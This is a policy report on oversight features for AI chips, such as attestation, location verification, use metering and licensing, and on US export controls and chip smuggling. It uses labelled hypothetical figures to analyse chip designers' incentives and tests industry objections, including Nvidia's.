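# Why chip makers adopt or resist oversight features in AI chips, and how policy can make adoption pay

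## Oversight features in AI chips, and who makes, buys and regulates the chips

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of machine learning. It multiplies large tables of numbers, doing many of the multiplications at the same time. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train AI models and run them for customers. An oversight feature is a function in such a chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) or in the server around it, that lets an outside party verify or limit the chip's use. The outside party may be a government, an auditor or the company that sold the chip. Much of the literature calls these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

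Ordinary electronics contain similar features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of iPhone security hardware that blocks unauthorised apps. Google uses comparable hardware to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But Google owns the chips it checks. An oversight feature has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and may have good reason to defeat the feature, and few commercial designs account for such an attacker. A function that nominally exists may therefore still need years of work before a government can rely on it.

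### What the features do

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and outsiders hold the matching public key. A security module records, for example, which firmware the chip has loaded, and signs the record with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the record came from that chip and is unaltered (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The customer's data and models stay private, and the statement does not give the chip's location or its user's name. Advanced AI chips already contain such keys, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), so basic attestation needs software but no new hardware.

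Location verification means checking that a chip is in, or not in, a given region after its sale. The ping-based form times the chip's reply to a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs its reply with its private key so that a different machine closer to the server cannot answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip adds about 100 km to the chip's maximum distance from the server. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km.

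The method gives a maximum distance, which is usually much greater than the real one because cables take detours, routers hold packets in queues, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. The method is therefore good at ruling out locations but poor at pinpointing the chip. For example, Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules it out. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan or in the next street behind a congested line. Replies to several servers narrow the region down, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each one.

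A cheating owner can easily slow the replies, but that only widens the circle, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst. Faster replies would be more useful to a smuggler. Both papers mention "dark fibre", spare private cable that avoids the detours of the public internet. It can fool a verifier who converts delay into distance at typical internet speeds, but not one who uses the 200 km limit, because light cannot travel through the glass any faster. A radio or satellite link can beat that limit, since radio waves travel at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore draw the 10-millisecond circle at 1,500 km, which in the Singapore example still does not reach Hainan. More serious attacks are to copy the private key into another chip or to take control of the server that does the timing.

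Location verification probably needs only a firmware update on chips that already have keys, plus a network of servers. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that fewer than five hundred servers would give good accuracy worldwide. It also explains that GPS is unsuitable because a cheat can fake the signals, which often fail to reach the inside of a data centre anyway. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to the servers, so no one can verify its location this way between export and installation.

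Use metering counts the work that a chip does, which might be measured in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data transfers to memory or electricity. The chip signs the total so that an outsider can trust it without seeing the model. The EU AI Act already depends on such a total, because it places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and regulators currently rely on the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and power. Those counters exist for debugging, however, and anyone who controls the firmware interface can get at them. They might be good enough for a cooperative cloud company, but a tamper-resistant meter needs a small amount of new silicon. One proposal spreads 10,000 security blocks across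 the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari still classes on-chip metering as a research project because no working prototype exists.

A meter on one chip reveals little about a training run on 100,000 of them, because the operator could report some chips and leave out the rest. Limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth instead restrict the size of the cluster. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links. A bandwidth limit lets a small group of chips run at full speed but prevents the owner from joining many groups into one large training machine. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the maker fixes a set of chips that can exchange data quickly only with each other. In the second, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects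 to and limits their number, and a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower that limit.

Either version of the limit would probably require new chip designs, because the most secure way to enforce it is to encrypt everything that passes between chips and restrict access to the keys. The H100 has encryption circuits for its link to the host computer, and the fast links between chips would need them too. An attacker who breaks the protection on only a few chips could use them to connect groups that are meant to stay separate, whereas most other features would force an attacker to break every chip. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken the limit even if nobody tampered with the chips.

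Offline licensing is the most restrictive feature. The chip works only while it holds a valid, renewable licence key. A meter uses up the licence as the chip works, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Each licence names one device, so it cannot unlock another, and carries a sequence number, so the chip can reject old licences. (Intel already sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock functions in some of its processors.) CNAS thought firmware could deliver an early version on existing chips. It estimated that the hardened version, which has a dedicated security module, would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari adds another four years before enough chips in service would have it.

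### From the designer to the user

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD decides what a chip can do, designs its circuits and pays another firm to fabricate it. For nearly all advanced AI chips, that firm is TSMC of Taiwan, which holds close to 90% of the market for the most advanced manufacturing processes, according to International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026). People in this field usually use "manufacturer" to mean the designer of an AI chip, and the word has the same meaning in the following chapters.

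Some large buyers get their chips directly from Nvidia, and others buy complete machines from server makers such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo. The remaining chips go through a few big distributors, which seldom sell to end customers and instead supply small resellers scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald judge that it isn't feasible to follow the paperwork for every chip through this network.

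AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. All of the five except Meta rent out part of their capacity, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. A location check on a rented chip therefore identifies where the owner keeps it, but not who is using it or where the user is, which may be another continent.

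Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips by any measure, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, against 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for China's Huawei. These estimates are rough, because in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the high end of most ranges for chip volumes is about twice the low end. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy* put Nvidia at 92% of the market in February 2026.

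Much of the difference probably comes from Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres. Google's are called TPUs and Amazon's are called Trainium. The chips they keep add to the world's computing power but are never sold. Excluding those two companies and Huawei, Nvidia's share of computing power is about 94%. That figure is arguably more useful for a policy on exported chips, because a TPU in a Google data centre is unlikely to be smuggled. But the distinction between chips kept in-house and chips sold is becoming less clear. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* describes both companies selling their chips to others, and Google is supplying TPUs for data centres that Anthropic is building for itself.

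### Export controls in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports of advanced AI chips. The controls began in October 2022 and took much of their present form in a revision a year later. Whether a seller needs a licence depends first on the chip. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revised controls cover a chip if it passes a threshold for either total performance or performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise have got the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips.

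The second factor is the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran; groups D:1 and D:4 add others, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for licences to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most of the rest. BIS also considers the buyer's parent company, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country counts as Chinese.

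In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a far broader scheme that sorted the world into tiers. The government never enforced it, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds it. The new rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five more countries where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. In those countries, buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS will decide the other applications case by case.

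The same rule covers rented computing for the first time. A seller now needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 H100s.

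All these tests depend on facts that a buyer can misstate, and most of them apply before the chip is exported. Diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a buyer or country that was not allowed to have it, happens afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. A Malaysian shell company, which the smuggler had created for the purpose, bought them through a reseller. The smuggler put them in a nearby data centre for inspectors to see and afterwards sent them on to China. Setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most, while exposing one can take investigators years. In-person inspections can also fail to detect diversion. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which dummy servers with serial-number stickers replaced machines that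 had already gone to China.

Nobody knows how many chips leave this way. A widely quoted estimate for 2024 is about 100,000, but AI Frontiers reports that estimates range from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. BIS has a small budget and old technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough.

### Who would pay and who would benefit

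An oversight feature could help BIS see some of what it now misses, but only the chip designer can build one. The designer puts the private key into the silicon and signs the firmware, and a chip that checks signatures at start-up will not run firmware from anyone else. A government cannot add ping-based location verification to an Nvidia chip by itself, so proposals such as the Chip Security Act, a US bill on detecting diversion, make demands of industry.

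The designer would also bear much of the cost, in engineering, in running the servers, and above all in the risk that foreign customers distrust the feature and buy elsewhere. It would gain little directly, because it has already been paid for any chip that ends up in Shenzhen. Once a distributor or reseller has sold the chip on, US law holds the designer responsible only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion, a standard that includes a duty to follow up warning signs. Better enforcement mainly benefits the US government, its allies, and anyone a misused AI system might otherwise have harmed. Economists call a benefit to people outside a transaction a positive externality, and they usually predict that companies will supply too little of it.

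The prediction could be wrong, because O'Gara and colleagues point to two ways in which a designer might gain from the features. It could use them to enforce its own terms of sale, for instance by stopping customers from buying cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI models. And a government that can see where chips go might restrict sales to fewer countries. The second gain looks much larger for a company that sells worldwide, but the designer cannot secure it alone, because it would have to build the features first and then trust the government to keep the market open.

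## Working out whether a feature pays for the manufacturer

Whether an oversight feature is worthwhile for the chip designer depends on a few quantities, and the designer has good figures for only some of them.

### Costs

Engineering is the easiest cost to estimate, and for some features it is small. CNAS quotes an estimate of less than $1 million for software-only location verification.

Chip area and speed can matter more, because they affect every chip the designer sells. Firmware takes up no silicon, and even a tamper-resistant meter would need very little. A loss of speed would be worse, because buyers pay for computing power. A chip that runs 1% slower may have to sell for about 1% less, and the whole price cut comes out of profit. On annual sales of $60 billion, that would be $600 million.

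Delay is expensive too. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A redesign that held back such a product by a month would postpone $6 billion to $7 billion of sales. Most customers would presumably wait or buy the previous generation, but if a tenth of those sales went elsewhere for good, Nvidia would lose about $500 million in gross profit at its 74.8% margin. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer firmware, or to save new circuits for a chip still early in its design.

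Chip designers stress the loss of foreign customers more than any other cost. Nobody can observe that loss in advance, so it is best left as the unknown in the calculation.

A feature may also reveal things the designer would have to act on. Location checks, for example, would produce many of the warning signs that US law obliges the designer to follow up. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that OBON, a Bangkok company, bought about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, which allegedly went on to China. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre space to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is no "red flag". It could not have defended the sale that way for long if thousands of the chips had failed to confirm that they were in Thailand. But a designer that checks and acts on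 what it finds has a better defence than one that never checked, so the feature could raise or lower its liability.

Finally, adopting one feature may lead to requirements for stricter ones. Once a designer has proved that location verification works, legislators can more easily require it and then ask for more. O'Gara and colleagues already suggest that reliable location reports could help to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. A designer that fears this should subtract the expected cost of the stricter feature from what it hopes to gain by adopting the first.

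### Gains, and a rule for weighing them

A manufacturer's largest gain from oversight features is access to export markets. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that the features would persuade a government to roll back existing export controls, because the government would need extremely high confidence in them and would probably still want several layers of defence. They think it is more feasible for the features to stop controls from spreading to more countries.

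So the profit at stake comes mostly from countries that are still open, and China matters less than one might expect. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, puts Nvidia's revenue from less-advanced chips sold to the China region at $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. That is about 2% of its revenue, and Nvidia has told investors to expect nothing from China. By contrast, it booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. (Some of that is revenue from Taiwan and China, so the figure overstates demand in Southeast Asia.)

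Smuggling seems to lead to new limits. CNAS warned in 2024 that countries where investigators found smuggling, such as Singapore, might face stricter controls next. In November 2026, BIS began to require licences for five countries, including Singapore. About a week later, news emerged that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four of the five.

Two other gains do not depend on the government. Thieves have less reason to steal a chip that the owner can trace or lock. The designer can also enforce its own terms of sale, such as those for gaming chips, but only with a feature that limits how chips connect or what they compute. A location check would do little to enforce those terms.

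Leaving those two gains aside, the designer should adopt the feature if

(fall in the probability of new export limits) × (profit at risk) > (cost of the feature) + (profit on lost sales).

The first term is the *fall* in the probability, which can be zero even when the probability itself is high. If the government is going to restrict sales to Malaysia whatever the chips can do, the feature saves the manufacturer nothing.

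Lobbying may also be a cheaper way to reduce the risk. In a Senate hearing that Eastland describes, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies first claim on AI chips. Congress left the act out of its 2025 defence package after a lobbying effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. If a campaign of this size can remove a threat, the designer should count only the remaining risk when estimating the feature's benefit.

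### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A designer sells $60 billion of chips a year outside the United States, and new export limits would end $20 billion of those sales. The designer keeps 70% of each sale as profit, since the research is already paid for and the only added cost of another chip is making it. The profit at risk is therefore $14 billion a year.

The designer puts the chance of new limits at 15% without the feature and 5% with it. That 10-percentage-point drop is worth 0.10 × $14 billion = $1.4 billion. Engineering costs $50 million, which leaves $1.35 billion to cover lost customers.

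The designer's profit on foreign sales is 70% of $60 billion, or $42 billion, so losing 1% of those sales costs it $420 million. It breaks even if it loses $1.35 billion ÷ $42 billion, or about 3.2%, of its foreign sales. It comes out $510 million ahead if it loses 2% and $750 million behind if it loses 5%.

Doubling the engineering cost to $100 million would move the break-even point only from 3.2% to 3.1%. The estimate of political risk affects the result far more, and it is the number the designer has the least evidence for.

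The example so far assumes that every sale is legitimate. Suppose instead that $3 billion of the designer's sales end up with forbidden buyers, and the feature stops half of them. The designer then loses 70% of $1.5 billion, which is $1.05 billion. If it also loses 2% of its ordinary customers, a gain of $510 million becomes a loss of $540 million. The table gives the break-even point for three estimates of how much the feature reduces the risk.

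| Fall in the risk of new limits | Value to the designer | Break-even loss of foreign sales, no diverted sales | Break-even loss, with $1.5bn of diverted sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $0.42bn | 0.9% | none: the designer loses money even if every customer stays |
| 10 points | $1.40bn | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 30 points | $4.20bn | 9.9% | 7.4% |

Nvidia is much bigger than the designer in the example. In November 2026, it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter. But the break-even percentages barely change if every sales figure grows by the same factor.

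### The seller's interest in diverted sales

A designer earns its normal margin on a chip that a smuggler buys through a front company, so it loses a sale whenever a location check stops such a purchase. The designer doesn't earn the smuggler's markup, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged.

This interest does not prove misconduct. Nvidia says it has followed the rules, and Engadget reported in October 2026 that nobody had accused the company of abetting smuggling. But the same interest could weaken Nvidia's checks even if nobody intends to help a smuggler. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave inspections of customers' sites to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell.

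The money involved depends on how many chips are smuggled, and estimates differ widely. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI more recently estimated that smugglers had brought in the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

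Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which involve about 157,000 chips, then adjusts down for allegations that may be wrong and up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are reasonably close given that the methods have little in common beyond some shared cases. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

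Other methods also suggest that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts that to 1.5 million to 2.1 million chips, assuming that the chips alone draw the 1.5 gigawatts. If the figure also covers the rest of the server and the cooling, there are fewer chips.

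At the low end, C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It says this is almost certainly an understatement because it counted only chips named in the documents. Nvidia gave a figure of "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases leave out diversion the authorities have not caught, so this figure is also closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

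None of these sources calculates how much the designer earns from diversion, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI values about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each. At that price, the 280,000 chips it estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have cost nearly $9 billion, with a range of about $3 billion to $23 billion based on its low and high estimates of the number of chips. Server makers keep part of that. For comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in one quarter of that year, and even half of 1% of its current data-centre sales would be about $2 billion a year. The invented $3 billion is therefore not too high for a company of Nvidia's size, although it is a much smaller share of Nvidia's sales than of the invented designer's.

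The hypothetical designer would not lose the money if it had more orders than chips. Nvidia (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and in October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that servers with the old A100 chip had tripled in price. In such a market, a chip that a smuggler cannot buy, or that a suspicious foreign customer turns down, goes to the next customer in the queue. If the designer can sell every such chip to someone else, the feature costs it only the $50 million of engineering.

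But a shortage also shrinks the gain from adopting. If the shortage is still going on when new export limits arrive, the designer can sell the $20 billion of chips it can't export to buyers elsewhere, so the limits do it little harm. The best time to adopt is therefore during a shortage that the designer expects to end before the limits would arrive. Nvidia has reason to think about when the shortage will end, because it has committed to $390 billion of future supply and will need buyers for the chips.

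Reselling also works only if other customers want the same chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within earlier US controls. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the unsold chips and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, according to a summary of its accounts (Game Industry Library, 2025).

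Some of the blocked Chinese buyers would instead rent chips legally in other countries, from data centres that have to buy those chips. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. While this route was open, location checks would have moved some sales from smugglers to cloud companies at no loss to Nvidia. The November 2026 rule on rented computing restricts the route, so Nvidia is more likely to lose a sale each time a feature stops a smuggled one.

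### Why neither of two rivals moves first

A designer also has to guess what its competitors will do. Suppose two designers, A and B, each have the sales, margin and engineering cost from the worked example, but no diverted sales. The other figures here are also invented.

If both designers adopt the feature, customers who dislike it can switch only to suppliers outside the United States. Each designer loses 1% of its foreign sales but ends up $930 million better off. If A adopts alone, smugglers switch to B's chips, so the government still has reason to impose new limits and A's risk of facing them does not fall. A also loses 5% of its foreign sales to B. Including engineering costs, A ends up $2.15 billion worse off.

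B gains $2.1 billion of profit from A's former customers. But B is now the only source of chips that are easy to smuggle, and the chance of limits aimed at its products rises by 25 percentage points, an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Overall, B loses $1.4 billion, so it would have done better to adopt the feature too.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +$0.93bn, B +$0.93bn | A −$2.15bn, B −$1.40bn |
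| **A does not adopt** | A −$1.40bn, B −$2.15bn | A 0, B 0 |

Each designer would accept the feature if its rival had it, and adopting alone is the worst result in the table. A would go first if it could count on B to follow at once. But B may need years to add the feature to its chips, and A would lose customers in the meantime. A also can't see B's estimates of the political risk, which may be quite different from its own. On these numbers, A should move first only if it is at least 70% sure that B will follow. Economists who study technical standards call this excess inertia, meaning that companies keep the old standard even though all of them would be better off with the new one.

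The result depends on the extra limits that B would face as the only holdout. Without them, B keeps the whole $2.1 billion by staying out and gets only $930 million by joining, so it stays out. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by staying out no matter what the other does, and both end up with nothing.

If a lone holdout would suffer, a joint announcement or a common standard might be enough, because each company wants to keep its promise once it trusts the other to do the same. If a lone holdout would profit, the promise will not last, and the government has to make adopting the feature more profitable than holding out, for example by making exports easier only for chips that have it.

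### Benefits that the designer cannot charge for

Even a designer with no rivals would adopt these features too rarely, because its calculation leaves out most of the people who benefit. In the worked example with a 5% loss of foreign sales, the feature costs the designer $750 million more than it brings in. If better enforcement is worth $2 billion to the public, the country as a whole would gain $1.25 billion from the feature, but the designer would still refuse. If the public paid the designer $1 billion to adopt it, the designer would end up $250 million ahead and the public $1 billion ahead.

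Research on the economics of computer security has found that companies also spend too little on security when other people bear the losses from an attack. Some customers will still pay for ordinary security, such as a bank that wants a server that is hard to break into. But an oversight feature protects outsiders from the chip's owner. Dishonest buyers want to avoid it and most honest buyers get little from it, so the designer can't recover its cost by raising the price.

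The public benefit is much harder to estimate. Halving the flow of smuggled chips might remove a substantial part of China's AI computing power, if Epoch AI's middle estimate is about right. No market puts a price on that, and analysts would value it differently. SemiAnalysis argues that access to American hardware weakens Chinese developers' incentive to adopt domestic chips. If that is right, stopping smugglers would also help Chinese chip makers grow, which would offset some of the benefit. The externality argument supports some public payment or pressure, but the amount depends on how one weighs these effects.

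### When one company dominates

A second externality is that one designer can benefit from another's feature. If A's feature persuades the government to leave Malaysia open, B can sell there too without paying for the feature. Nvidia's position largely removes this problem. Because it sells by far the most AI chips, it would keep most of the benefit of an open market. Its customers also have fewer alternatives, so it risks less by moving first. And the government can get the feature into most exported chips by persuading a single company.

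But nearly all the diverted sales are also Nvidia's, and a company of its size can afford a long campaign against new rules. Its dominance is also not secure. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, their supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If Google sells many of them abroad, Nvidia will again have a large rival.

In a partial shift towards oversight, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The new BIS rule had taken effect 11 days earlier. Congress was also applying pressure. Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions there that week, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen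 Huang faces lawmakers*, and by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill.

The timing fits the profit rule. The threat of further limits had grown, and Congress had become more likely to require a location check anyway. A designer that expects to pay for a feature next year loses little by starting work on it now.

Nvidia also started with smaller foreign firms, which have fewer alternatives and operate in the markets where US officials worry most about diversion. The requirement leaves out the giant US cloud companies, which are Nvidia's largest customers and the best able to design their own chips. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement, while Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries.

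## Testing the chip makers' objections

For most of the 18 months before that announcement, Nvidia and its trade associations told Congress that location checks were impractical, dangerous or bad for exports. Some of these objections are sound, but which ones depends mostly on the feature under discussion.

### The industry's case

Nvidia set out its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer. The post begins with machines that depend on Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. If an outsider can switch a processor off remotely, a hacker who gains that access can do the same, perhaps to every processor of that type. Security engineers work to remove single points of failure, and Nvidia argued that no government should order a company to add one. It cited the Clipper chip,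 a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. It made one exception, for "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as the function that finds a lost phone.

The trade associations focused on practicality. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. They also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first, and pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks. In March 2026 the SIA still called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible",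 according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a location feature could create security risks for American and allied buyers, who use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the feature could learn where sensitive military or commercial systems are. A worse flaw might let the attacker disable them, and old chips could keep such flaws for as long as they stayed in service. The Center also doubts that the information would be worth the risk, because BIS could not tell from location alone whether a chip in Singapore was part of Google's cloud or belonged to a Chinese shell company. It expects extra components, power use and processing to slow the chips down, which would encourage buyers to look elsewhere.

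### Sorting the objections

If a chip maker says a feature is technically impossible, one working example refutes the claim, whoever built it, but only for that feature and under those conditions. If the chip maker says the feature would be unsafe, an analyst can assume that an attacker has taken full control of it and list what the attacker can now do that they could not do before. If the chip maker says the feature would reduce sales, the best evidence is what customers buy when they have a choice.

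Companies do not always make clear which claim they are making. "Burdensome" could mean any of them, so an official who hears the word should ask what exactly would be hard. Checking which feature the objection concerns also helps. In its August post, Nvidia attacks remote off-switches, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* noted that the bill then before Congress called for location checks and would not mandate kill switches. Most of the post therefore has little bearing on location checks, and its exception for user-controlled software arguably covers these checks.

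Nvidia also argued that its chips were not being smuggled. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He thought it implausible that anyone could smuggle such large and heavy servers, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. By October 2026 the company was describing the known diversion as insignificant beside the computing power that China already had, Infobae reports. On 3 December Huang conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, so Nvidia can now dispute only the scale of the smuggling. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the leak among "our customers' customers' customer".

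### Can a designer locate its chips?

Nvidia's public position in May 2025 was that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays that former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that Nvidia went further in private that year. They recall hearing that location tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool even then.

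Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips. This shows that tracking is possible, but not that it would catch a dishonest buyer, because Google owns the chips it tracks.

The H100 demonstration is better evidence against the claim about new technology. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. Transformer adds that the team timed the replies from Google's ordinary cloud servers. The prototype needed no new hardware, though it has not been tested on millions of chips or against someone determined to cheat.

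Nvidia then built its own location verification software. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated the optional software, which could indicate which country a chip was in. The software timed the chip's communication with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

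The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a small open-source program that sends readings from its servers to a cloud service. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a free tool that displays use, temperature, power consumption and faults, so an operator can spot an idle machine or a failing part. The program only reads data and does not change how the chips run. It works on the H100's generation and the two that followed, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On those two, it also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

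Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives admitted the point to him in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is weak evidence on its own, because he is a cosponsor of the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm what he said. But it is consistent with the product Nvidia had been offering customers for months.

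The SIA made its "potentially infeasible" objection three months after the news of Nvidia's own software. The association might reply that it speaks for many companies, and that a mandate would cover designers who have built no such software. But its letters are not independent of Nvidia. In CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, a former SIA official said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had come to dominate the association and that people became frustrated because it was "echoing what Nvidia was saying". The official is unnamed, but legislators should still be cautious about treating the same objection from a company and its trade association as two independent objections.

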